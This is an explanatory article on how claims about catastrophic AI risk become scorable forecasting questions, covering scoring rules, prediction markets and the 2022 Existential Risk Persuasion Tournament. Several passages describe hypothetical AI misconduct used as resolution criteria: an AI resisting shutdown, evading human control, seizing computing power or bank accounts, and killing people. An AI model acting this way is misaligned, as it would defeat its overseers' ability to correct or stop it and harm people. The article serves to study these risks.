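# Forecasting Questions, Prediction Markets and Bets as Tests of AI Risk Claims

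## How a claim about dangerous AI becomes a question that can be scored

Critics often say that nobody can test the warning that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. "AI may destroy us", for example, includes no date and no observation that would count against it. Since about 2017, researchers, forecasting websites and private bettors have tried to answer this criticism by turning parts of the warning into forecasting questions, which have a deadline and a written rule for deciding the answer. Settling a question by its rule is called resolution, and the result can be yes, no, a number or void.

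A proponent, in this dispute, is someone who gives a substantial probability to AI causing a catastrophe this century. A skeptic gives that outcome a very low probability, or doubts that AI will soon be capable enough to cause it. If the two put different probabilities on the same question, its resolution will favor one of them, and a scoring rule can state by how much. (Whether a result of this kind tells anyone much about the catastrophe itself is a separate argument.)

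### Writing the question

Phrased as a question, the claim "AI systems will start to evade human control" is roughly what *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) calls a proto-question. Its general meaning is clear, but its wording is too loose for anyone to settle it objectively. Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts, has a test for this that it credits to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* ask authors to imagine giving the question to a genuine clairvoyant and to consider whether she could say definitively what happened. One of the guide's examples of a question that has difficulty passing is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" The question doesn't define "goal", so even a clairvoyant who could see every event of the next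 decade would have to ask what counts as one.

So the question writer has to pick an event. On Manifold, a site where people trade with play money, a user picked resistance to being switched off for the question *Will an AI system be known to have resisted shutdown*. This is much narrower than evading control. An AI that lied to its overseers about its work, or gathered money and computing power without permission, would have evaded control in the ordinary sense, but its actions would count here only if it took them to avoid shutdown.

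The question also needs a threshold for what counts. The Manifold question asks for concrete steps that either worked or had a plausible chance of working against intelligent humans. A chatbot that pleads with its user to stay on does not count, nor does a model that writes about resisting shutdown in its private notes but does nothing. The steps must happen in the real world, not in a simulation. The AI must also take them on its own initiative, which rules out studies designed to provoke the behavior. A proponent of the risk claim might think this excludes the best early warning available.

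Other questions use a threshold in dollars. Manifold's *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* resolves Yes if developers try to disable or destroy a system of their own that cost at least $5 million, after it has done something like requisition a large amount of computing power or take over a bank account. Because the result depends on the developers' response, the question would stay at No if they saw the behavior and carried on, although a proponent of the risk claim would presumably find that worse.

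The shutdown question had a deadline at the end of 2024, but the original claim had none. A proponent who expected trouble around 2030 can therefore accept a No for 2024 without giving up the claim.

Somebody also has to be able to find out whether the incident happened, so the question counts only "known" incidents. Its author would accept either evidence compelling enough to convince him by itself or a report that the relevant experts widely believed, and he put the bar at around 90% certainty. This excludes every incident that nobody noticed or that a company kept quiet, which is an awkward omission for a claim about systems escaping oversight.

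The author listed examples for unclear cases. A consumer drone that flies off because it has learned that its owner intends to shut it down would count, if a major news organization confirmed the story. A military drone that attacks its operator, with no further details available, would not count, because something other than resistance to shutdown might explain the attack. The author would use his best judgment for anything else. He resolved the question NO on January 1, 2025.

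By then the claim had become roughly that, before 2025, one Manifold user would receive good evidence that an AI, unprompted and outside any experiment, had taken steps against its own shutdown that might have worked. The NO resolution answers that claim. How much it bears on the claim about human control depends on how closely the reader thinks the two are connected.

Questions less precise than this tend to be hard to resolve later. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell dishes of cultured meat for under $100. Near the end of 2021 it was unclear what "regularly" or even "restaurant" meant, and the parties needed an arbiter. Precise questions can also fail, because the fine print may not match the headline. *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong,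 points to a market on the exchange Kalshi where many traders lost real money over such a mismatch. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* has moderators check that the headline is neither stronger nor weaker than the criteria.

Even careful authors write some questions that nobody can settle. Bosse and colleagues had AI agents write 1,499 questions. The researchers estimate that about 4% needed annulling, compared with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus. Their estimate rests on three void questions in a hand-checked sample of 100, so the difference may not be real. One of the three was void because a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection it relied on. Metaculus asks authors for fall-back criteria to cover such cases.

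### Scoring the forecast

The most common score is the Brier score. Write p for the forecast probability and o for the outcome, with o = 1 if the event happened and o = 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an AI incident a 20% chance scores 0.04 if it does not happen and 0.64 if it does. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. On Bosse and colleagues' questions, the AI models Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 scored 0.134 and 0.149. About 29% of those questions resolved yes, so a forecaster who answered 29% to each would have scored about 0.21.

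The logarithmic score looks only at the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Log score = log₂(probability given to the actual outcome)

A perfect logarithmic score is zero, and more negative scores are worse. The same 20% forecast scores log₂(0.8) = −0.32 if the incident does not occur and log₂(0.2) = −2.32 if it does.

Both rules make honesty the best policy, and the proof is short. Suppose a forecaster really believes the probability is q but reports p. The Brier score she expects is

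q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

She has no control over the first term, and the second is zero only when p = q. Under the log score she expects q·log₂(p) + (1 − q)·log₂(1 − p). The slope of this in p is proportional to q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is positive while p is below q, zero at p = q and negative above it, so the peak is again at the honest answer. This is a real property of the formulas, and plausible alternatives lack it. If the penalty were the plain distance between p and o, the expected penalty would be q + p(1 − 2q), a straight line in p, and anyone who believed a danger had a 20% chance would do best by reporting zero. (The proof does assume that she wants a good score on average. In a contest with one prize for first place, exaggeration can pay.)

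The Brier and log scores diverge at extreme probabilities, where forecasts of catastrophe tend to be. Suppose one skeptic says 1%, another says 0.01%, and the event happens. Their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.9998, but their log scores are −6.6 and −13.3. A forecaster who said exactly zero would have a log score of minus infinity.

The log score can also compare two people. The difference between their scores is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they gave to what happened, measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2. Suppose a proponent gives an incident a 20% chance and a skeptic gives it 2%. If it happens, the proponent gains log₂(0.20/0.02) = 3.3 bits on the skeptic. Each bit doubles the odds, so an onlooker who trusted the two equally should now favor the proponent's view by ten to one. If it doesn't happen, the skeptic gains log₂(0.98/0.80) = 0.29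 bits, and the onlooker should favor the skeptic's view by only about 1.2 to one. At these probabilities, it takes eleven or twelve questions where the incident doesn't happen to offset one where it does.

That lopsidedness is fair, since the proponent also gave an 80% chance that the event would not happen, but it means that a correct skeptic is vindicated slowly. If the skeptic's 2% is correct, he gains an average of 0.22 bits per question and needs about 20 independent questions to reach odds of twenty to one. Closer disagreements need many more, and separating a correct 70% from a mistaken 60% with the same confidence takes about 140. Questions about AI are also rarely independent, because one surprising model can settle a dozen of them the same way.

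### Where people forecast

Four sites recur in the AI debate. They differ in what people risk and in who decides the answer.

| Site | Stake | Who settles the question | Fees and interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | Real money, held as a digital dollar | Anyone may propose an outcome; disputes can go to a vote | Fee varies by subject, none on geopolitics; 4% a year on some long-dated positions |
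| Kalshi | Real money | The exchange, from the contract's terms and named source | Fee on most trades; 3.5% a year on cash and positions |
| Manifold | Play money | Usually the person who wrote the question | No real money at stake |
| Metaculus | Reputation | The site's administrators | No trading |

On Polymarket, a proposed outcome becomes final if nobody challenges it within two hours (Gebele and Matthes, 2026, *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*). Kalshi decides outcomes itself, which can take from one hour to more than twelve, mostly spent waiting for data from the source (Kalshi, *Market Outcomes*). Kalshi pays interest only to eligible users in the United States with an average balance of at least $250, and the rate can change at any time.

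Forecasters on Metaculus enter probabilities instead of trading, and each builds a public track record. The site combines their forecasts into one, taking those records into account. Staff should be able to settle a question in about 15 minutes unless the matter is important. This excludes much of what proponents worry about, but Manifold covers some of it because a question's author there can simply promise to use judgment.

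### What a price means

A market contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. If it trades at 20 cents, someone who thinks the event has a 30% chance expects to gain 10 cents by buying it. Someone who thinks the chance is 10% expects to gain the same amount by taking the other side for 80 cents. The price settles where the two sides balance, and people read a price of 20 cents as a 20% probability.

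Economists disagree about how far that reading holds. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) reviews the argument. Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz showed that the price equals the average belief, weighted by budget, if traders value money logarithmically (a doubling of wealth is worth the same to rich and poor). Charles Manski objected that if traders care only about expected gain, the price leaves the average belief far less certain. If all traders have the same budget and stake all of it, a price of 20 cents means that the YES side has put up a fifth of the money. A fifth of the traders therefore hold beliefs above 20% and the rest hold beliefs below it, so the average could be anything from about 4% to about 36%.

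Prediction markets have often done well. Across five US presidential elections, the Iowa Electronic Markets came closer to the result than polls did in 74% of 964 comparisons. But a market can be accurate overall without being well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often such events happen. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) points out that good overall accuracy does not guarantee good calibration at very high or very low prices, which are the prices that matter for disasters.

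Fees are the smallest problem. Polymarket charged the trader who accepted an existing offer

fee = number of shares × rate × price × (1 − price)

with a rate of 0.04 for technology markets, under rules that ran until November 20, 2026. A hundred shares at 5 cents cost $5 plus a fee of 19 cents, so nobody would bother to correct an error smaller than a fifth of a cent per share. Kalshi has used the same formula with 0.07, rounded up to the next cent, and the 1.75 cents per contract at a price of 50 cents that InGame (2026), a trade publication, reports fits it.

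Having money locked up until a market resolves matters far more. During 2025 Polymarket ran a market on whether Jesus Christ would return that year, and for months NO traded around 96 cents. Gebele and Matthes interpret buying NO as making a loan, so the price doesn't imply a 4% chance of the Second Coming. The buyer puts up 96 cents, waits most of a year and earns about 4.2%, roughly what the money might have earned elsewhere. They write the price as the probability multiplied by a discount that grows with the wait. The discount can severely distort prices on long-range AI questions. A trader who can get 4% a year elsewhere will pay at most 68 cents today for a certain dollar in ten years, so if a few enthusiasts keep the price of YES at 32 cents on something impossible, that trader has no financial reason to bet against them.

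The discount traders apply for waiting pushes prices toward the middle. At a price of 20 cents, a two-cent mispricing is 10% of a YES buyer's stake but only 2.5% of a NO buyer's, so traders who think a low price should be lower have less incentive to trade. Lionel Page and Robert Clemen studied 1,787 markets on the former exchange Intrade and found that prices were reasonably calibrated near the deadline but significantly biased far from it. On Polymarket, Gebele and Matthes found that adjusting for the discount removes 48% to 88% of the link between waiting time and underpricing in near-certain contracts.

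Paying interest on open positions should help. Maresca tested this with language models as traders and found that a two-year wait moved prices by only 0.72 percentage points, and that interest removed about 83% of the loss in accuracy. But simulated traders are weak evidence about people, and as of February 2026 the real interest policies were too recent for any market lasting much more than a year to have run from start to finish under them. A correction estimated on elections also would not transfer safely to AI. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) finds that calibration on Kalshi and Polymarket varies with the subject, the time left and the size of the trade.

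Thin trading is another problem. The Manifold shutdown question drew 36 traders, and the most successful made 204 units of play money. With so few people and so little to win, one confident trader can set the price, and nobody has much reason to correct it.

### From benchmark scores to extinction

The most basic questions about AI concern scores on standard tests. For example, *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy, asks when a model will get the maximum score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. Anyone can settle that question from a published result, but it has little to do with whether the model is dangerous.

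Some questions are about dangerous abilities, which are closer to the worry than exam marks are. Metaculus' *Date of the first AI model capable of autonomous self-replication* (2024) had a median of November 2026 at one point, from two forecasters. To score such a question, someone has to build a test for the ability and decide what counts as passing. Even then, a model that can copy itself may never do so.

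Incidents come next, including the shutdown question and the one about systems that developers disable for seeking power. On Metaculus' *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down*, an early group of 12 forecasters put the probability at 70%. These questions and the ones below them can serve as near-term proxies, which people can settle within a few years and take as evidence about a later catastrophe, but only if the question's author picks a deadline earlier than 2050.

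Resolution criteria for questions about mass harm can exclude some of the harms that the original claim covers. Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause* uses a million deaths as its threshold and 2100 as its last date. It excludes deaths from human decisions, including war, in which AI was merely a tool. It also excludes incidents whose operators knew of the risk and ignored it. If a company released a system despite its own engineers' warnings and the system killed a million people, those deaths would not count.

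Many proponents are talking about extinction, the most severe outcome, but a market on it could not pay the winners because they would be dead. For questions about less severe outcomes that no published source can settle, the Open Philanthropy list proposes a "resolution council", a panel that would decide by judgment. The list still marks its question about extinction risk from ever larger training runs as probably unresolvable, because the council would not necessarily know more than the forecasters.

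## The 2022 tournament on existential risk and its first results

The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It asked people to forecast extinction, and covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good near-term proxies for the long-run outcomes are hard to find. The institute therefore also paid participants for persuading each other and for predicting each other's answers.

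### Who took part and what they did

Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accuracy on short-range questions such as who would win a foreign election. Nobody knew whether that skill would carry over to forecasts for the year 2100. The other 80 participants were experts on one of the risks or on existential risk in general, and only about 30 of them specialized in AI. (Rose Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, swaps the numbers of superforecasters and experts, but her own table has 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions.)

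In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, described its four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's. The organizers then put superforecasters and experts on separate teams and asked everyone to revise their forecasts. In the third stage, they merged these into mixed teams. In the last stage, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could update again.

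At every stage participants also explained their forecasts in writing, producing more than five million words in total. The tournament had 59 questions, and Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, reports that people typically spent dozens of hours on them. Everyone had to answer the questions about catastrophe and extinction. Each participant also got a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions, on subjects such as AI progress, and could answer more.

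The institute paid cash prizes for persuasion to the people whose teammates voted their comments and explanations the most useful. To reward accuracy, it could check forecasts for 2024 against events, but for dates after 2030 it paid people according to how well they had predicted the other participants' forecasts.

Karger says the organizers spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to the end of humanity. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years (now about 800 million people), and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people being left. Neither definition covers a future in which AI permanently takes control but leaves most people alive, although many proponents would call that an existential catastrophe.

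The threshold of 5,000 affected the arguments too. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes, and several teams doubted that an AI would bother to hunt down people who were no threat to it. Another team suggested that an AI might instead kill everyone as a side effect of lowering the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding.

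### The forecasts

Hadshar's post gives these median forecasts:

| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert, across experts of all kinds, put the chance of catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20% and the chance of extinction at 6%. The superforecasters' medians were 9% and 1%. The two groups differed most, in percentage points, on AI. They gave almost the same estimate, around 0.004%, for extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, so the experts were not more pessimistic about every risk.

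The groups disagreed less about whether powerful AI was coming. Experts expected an advanced system, defined by a long list of abilities, in 2046, and superforecasters expected it in 2060. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labor, or had changed the world as much as that would. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ from the table because not everyone answered the survey.) A typical superforecaster could therefore accept that such AI was coming and still think extinction very unlikely. The groups also disagreed widely about whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. AI experts gave this a 25% chance, and superforecasters gave it 2% or 3%.

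It is unclear how seriously to take the exact figures. In a separate survey, several hundred members of the public gave a median of 2% for AI extinction by 2100. The researchers then showed the same people a list of rare events with their known probabilities, and the median fell to one in 30 million. In a follow-up without the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest number on the list, perhaps only to indicate that they thought the risk was very small. As of September 2024, the institute had not tried this on experts or superforecasters. These groups are more used to probabilities than the public and might move less, but a shift even a thousandth as large would greatly change the figures in the table.

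The sample could bias the figures in either direction. Concern about AI is common among effective altruists, and about 42% of the experts had attended one of their meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Karger suspects that some of the most worried experts stayed away because they were busy working on the risks. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong.

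Although their estimates of the chance of extinction differed eightfold, both groups gave AI the largest share when the institute asked them to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks.

### Four months of argument

Karger compared the private forecasts from the first stage with the final ones. The AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap in percentage points roughly halved, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. The superforecasters had also moved slightly away from the experts' initial median.

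Karger gave this change little weight. It is statistically significant if the forecasts are treated as independent, but that assumption is hard to defend because the forecasters had spent months arguing in teams. He also thought the experts might have been reacting to news about AI safety rather than to the superforecasters. A commenter on the institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so a change in the experts' median might partly reflect who stayed.

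Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, that neither side materially changed the other's views. They write that this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing evidence methodically, but is less puzzling if people look for confirmation of what they already believe when events are unlikely to embarrass them. As support, they report that strong proponents of AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

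The second finding suggests poor judgment about other people. The first is weaker evidence, because someone who thinks the danger will come from systems nobody has built yet should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100, whether or not she is fooling herself.

Several participants blamed the format. One wrote in a comment on the announcement that he had often changed his mind in conversation but doubted he ever had in a comment thread, and that he kept wanting to set up calls during the tournament. Another spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast. Responses usually took more than a week, and by then he had forgotten his own reasoning. Most of his dozen teammates used anonymous usernames, and many of their notes looked hastily written.

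Other participants were more critical. One recalled that only about a third of his team joined the discussion, and that one member believed nothing could end humanity unless God decided to. Another saw people give an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, even though anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. Two doubted that the organizers had been strict about who counted as a superforecaster. A superforecaster who took AI risk more seriously than most complained that having 59 questions left too little discussion of each, and would have preferred to focus on a few cruxes.

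Karger, who read the debates as they happened, saw some of the same problems. In one exchange, an expert cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk, a superforecaster answered that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence, and they got no further. He also saw people concede a point and revise their forecasts when someone mentioned a fact they had missed. Bad debate may explain some of the deadlock but probably not all of it, because a 2023 follow-up gave two opposed groups much more structure and they hardly converged either.

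### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check

The institute scored forecasts for the later dates with a method called intersubjective scoring, or reciprocal scoring. On the question about AI extinction by 2100, a participant gave her own probability and then predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. Once the forecasts were in, the organizers could score her by how close her predictions were to the groups' actual answers. If the medians were 3% for the experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters, someone who had predicted 4% and 0.5% would score much better than someone who had predicted 20% and 10%.

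Her own probability plays no part in that score. To see this, suppose that the penalty is the squared distance between her prediction r and the group's median m, as in the Brier score. The penalty she expects is

(variance of m) + (r − expected value of m)²

This is smallest when r equals her expectation of what the group will say. It does not include her own probability of extinction, so she would earn the same whether she thought the chance was 0.001% or 40%.

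Scoring forecasters on how well they predict other people's answers can still encourage careful thinking indirectly. If a forecaster expects the others to be competent and to see the same evidence, working out the right answer is a good way to guess theirs, and an argument that convinces her will probably convince some of them. She also has a reason to read what the other side has written. Hadshar cites some evidence that people who score well by this method are also more accurate on short-range questions, but nobody has shown that this extends to long-range ones.

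Intersubjective scoring can't reward someone for being right when most people are wrong. One of the tournament's questions was when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance to the date when it happened. The best prediction of the superforecasters' answer would have been 2.3%, so a forecaster who correctly expected the gold medal by then would have earned nothing extra. This is a serious limitation for a debate in which each side believes the other is making a large shared mistake.

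Participants who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. Among AI experts in the top fifth by this measure, the median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. Among superforecasters in the top fifth, it was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts was only five people, so skeptics have only limited evidence here that better judges worry less. Superforecasters also did better than experts on this measure only because they were better at predicting each other's forecasts, not the experts'. They are a fairly small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

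A more basic problem is that people tend to assume others think as they do. Most of the answers participants had to predict were low, so those who relied on their own opinions would score better if their own estimates were low too. Low estimates would therefore be linked to better scores even if those estimates were wrong.

### The questions that had resolved by mid-2025

By the middle of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could compare 38 forecasts with events. It counts 172 questions in all, presumably because many of the original 59 asked about several dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four measures of AI progress:

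| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups had expected much slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. (The olympiad result also bore on a bet between two AI risk researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky.) If we treat each group's figure as one person's forecast, the log score puts the experts ahead by 1.2, 1.8, 1.1 and 1.9 bits on the four questions, for a total of 6.0 bits, or odds of about 65 to one in favor of the experts' view of AI progress. But this total assumes that the questions are independent, and all four came out as they did largely because language models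 improved faster than expected. If the four results count as one surprise, the evidence amounts to about 1.5 bits, or odds of less than three to one.

An earlier contest had a similar result. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023 and found that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. By the second year the AI researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

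The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but this made them more accurate only on AI. Their better result on AI is therefore hard to credit to a general feel for how technology develops.

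The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, and the differences were not statistically significant. A comparison group of educated members of the public was far less accurate, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 3rd.

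Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on those. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

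### Did the better forecasters worry more or less?

The institute had hoped that short-range results would help people decide whose long-range forecasts to trust. It compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of the risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant. The institute concludes that short-range accuracy has so far provided only limited evidence about whose views on long-term risk are most credible.

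A weak link could easily have gone unnoticed. Among 169 people, chance alone will often produce a correlation of up to about 0.15 in either direction, so anything smaller than that looks like nothing. Luck in the accuracy scores also shrinks whatever link exists:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that reflects skill)

If a quarter of the variation reflects lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.25 would show up as about 0.125, too small to distinguish from noise. The real share could be higher or lower, but there were only 38 questions, and several had correlated outcomes. Among the 30 or so AI experts alone, even a correlation of 0.35 could be due to chance.

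The problem is worse because the resolved questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture as well as AI. A forecaster who correctly expected hydrogen to stay expensive improved her accuracy score, but it is hard to see why that should show that she is a better judge of whether AI will escape human control.

Restricting the comparison to AI might not have helped much. Before any results were in, Karger compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found hardly any short-range questions on which their medians were very different. The outcomes of most of these questions therefore could not have favored either group over the other, and in 2024 Karger expected the results to be muddled.

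This also limits what proponents can claim from the AI benchmarks. The experts, who were the more worried group, did better on them, but their greater knowledge of AI is enough to explain that. Karger reports that even experts who expected different trends in the cost of training the largest models did not differ much on risk. Skeptics can't simply appeal to the superforecasters' track record either, because in this tournament superforecasters were no more accurate than experts overall and were less accurate on AI.

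### What the 2030 questions may add

The next large set of questions resolves in 2030, and the two groups do disagree on some of them. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, the experts will gain about 3.2 bits, or odds of nine to one. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will gain only 0.12 bits. The result depends on one person's opinion, though, and on what he takes "artificial general intelligence" to mean.

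Other questions concern the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and the share of the US economy that comes from software and information services. These may be more useful than benchmark scores, because the groups were far apart on how much AI would change the economy, and Karger thinks this disagreement helps explain why they differ on risk.

The 2030 questions about catastrophe itself will give almost no evidence about which group forecasts better unless a catastrophe happens. AI experts gave AI catastrophe by 2030 a 0.35% chance, and superforecasters gave it 0.01%. If it does not happen, the result will favor the superforecasters by about 0.005 bits, and it would take about 200 independent results like that to add up to one bit.

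When more questions have resolved, the institute can also test whether people who forecast well over eight years view risk differently from people who forecast well over two. But participants stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anyone who has changed their view of AI since then will still be scored in 2030 on their old forecasts.

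## The search for near-term questions that would move both sides

Few of the 2022 tournament's short-range questions divided the forecasters who feared AI from those who didn't. The Forecasting Research Institute has also run two studies to find better questions, called cruxes, whose answers would noticeably change someone's view of the main dispute. To rank the candidates, the researchers needed a way to measure in advance how much a forecaster should expect to learn from each answer.

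### How much an answer should teach

Write U for the catastrophe and C for some earlier event, such as a test in which an AI turns out to be able to copy itself. A forecaster's probability for U on the assumption that C happens is a conditional forecast, and she has a second one for the case where C doesn't happen. Together they have to match what she believes today:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U if C) + P(not C) × P(U if not C)

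The reason is that a catastrophe must come either with C or without it. Today's forecast is therefore the average of the forecasts she expects to hold once she knows the answer, weighted by the chance of each answer. If that average were higher, she would be expecting to become more worried, so she should already be more worried.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe a skeptic who caught themselves breaking this rule. The participant put the probability of catastrophe at one in a hundred million, then guessed on a call that there was a 50% chance they would change that forecast over the next seven years, almost certainly upwards. The participant realized that the forecast might be too low, and their next one was ten times higher.

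The rule also limits how much anyone can expect their forecast to change. A skeptic whose forecast is 0.1% can assign at most a 10% chance to learning something that raises it to 1%, because that possibility alone contributes 0.1% to the average of her possible future forecasts.

Since expected rises and falls cancel out, the average change in a forecast is always zero and can't show how informative a question is. Rosenberg and colleagues use the logarithmic score instead. Their measure, value of information, is the improvement in her log score on U that a forecaster expects from learning whether C happens. Suppose the answer moves her from p to q. Judged by her new forecast, the expected improvement is

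gain = q × log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) × log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This is zero if she stays where she was and positive if she moves in either direction. (Statisticians call it the Kullback–Leibler divergence.) Each answer has its own gain, so

value of information = P(C) × (gain if C happens) + P(not C) × (gain if it doesn't)

The result is hard to interpret by itself, so the researchers compare it with the value of a perfect crystal ball. Someone at p expects the ball to show a catastrophe with probability p, which would improve her log score by log₂(1/p). With probability 1 − p it will show none, which would improve her score by log₂(1/(1 − p)). The most that any question can offer her is therefore

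maximum = p × log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1/(1 − p))

This is the entropy of her forecast, the standard measure of her uncertainty. Dividing the value of information by this entropy gives the share of her uncertainty that she can expect the question to remove. Rosenberg and colleagues report maximums of about 0.24 for a forecast of 25% and 0.0034 for a forecast of 0.1%, which are these entropies in base-10 logarithms. The choice of base does not affect the share.

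They illustrate the scale with a proponent and a skeptic who each have a crux with a 20% chance of happening:

| | Proponent | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast now | 25% | 1% |
| Forecast if the crux happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Forecast if it doesn't | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Gain if it happens | 0.178 bits | 0.0253 bits |
| Gain if it doesn't | 0.0082 bits | 0.0033 bits |
| Value of information | 0.042 bits | 0.0077 bits |
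| Maximum | 0.811 bits | 0.081 bits |
| Share of uncertainty removed | 5.2% | 9.5% |

The skeptic expects to gain less than a fifth as many bits as the proponent. Her percentage is still larger because she has only a tenth as much uncertainty to remove.

The example matches the researchers' results for each participant's most informative question. The median share was 5.29% among proponents and 9.53% among skeptics. These figures may somewhat overstate how informative the questions were, because each participant rated dozens of them, spending about ten minutes on most, and the highest of many rough estimates is often too high.

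### Whether an answer brings two people closer

A question can teach two people a lot and still leave them as far apart as before. For this reason Rosenberg and colleagues have a second measure, value of discrimination, for pairs. They define the disagreement between two people as what the first would gain in log score by adopting the second's forecast if the second is right, plus what the second would gain by adopting the first's if the first is right. For forecasts a and b, the sum simplifies to

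disagreement = (a − b) × log₂(odds of a ÷ odds of b)

Value of discrimination is the pair's disagreement now minus the disagreement they can expect after the answer. It is positive if the answer should bring them closer together and negative if it should move them further apart. The two people usually give C different probabilities, so the researchers use the geometric mean of their odds as a compromise.

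In their worked example, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 60% whether or not artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. Bob puts it at 1%, but would raise that to 60% if AGI arrived and lower it to 0.4% if it didn't. Alice gives AGI a 99% chance of arriving and Bob gives it 1%, so the compromise is 50%. Their disagreement about catastrophe is now 4.26 bits. It would fall to zero if AGI arrived and rise to 5.09 bits if it didn't, which averages 2.55 bits at the compromise probability. The question of whether AGI arrives should therefore remove about 40% of their disagreement, far more than anything the institute found among real people.

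### Eight weeks of argument between skeptics and proponents

In April and May 2023 the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a format in which opponents work together to agree on what evidence would change their minds. The eleven skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had all put the chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 below 1% in the earlier tournament. The eleven proponents were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The institute found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

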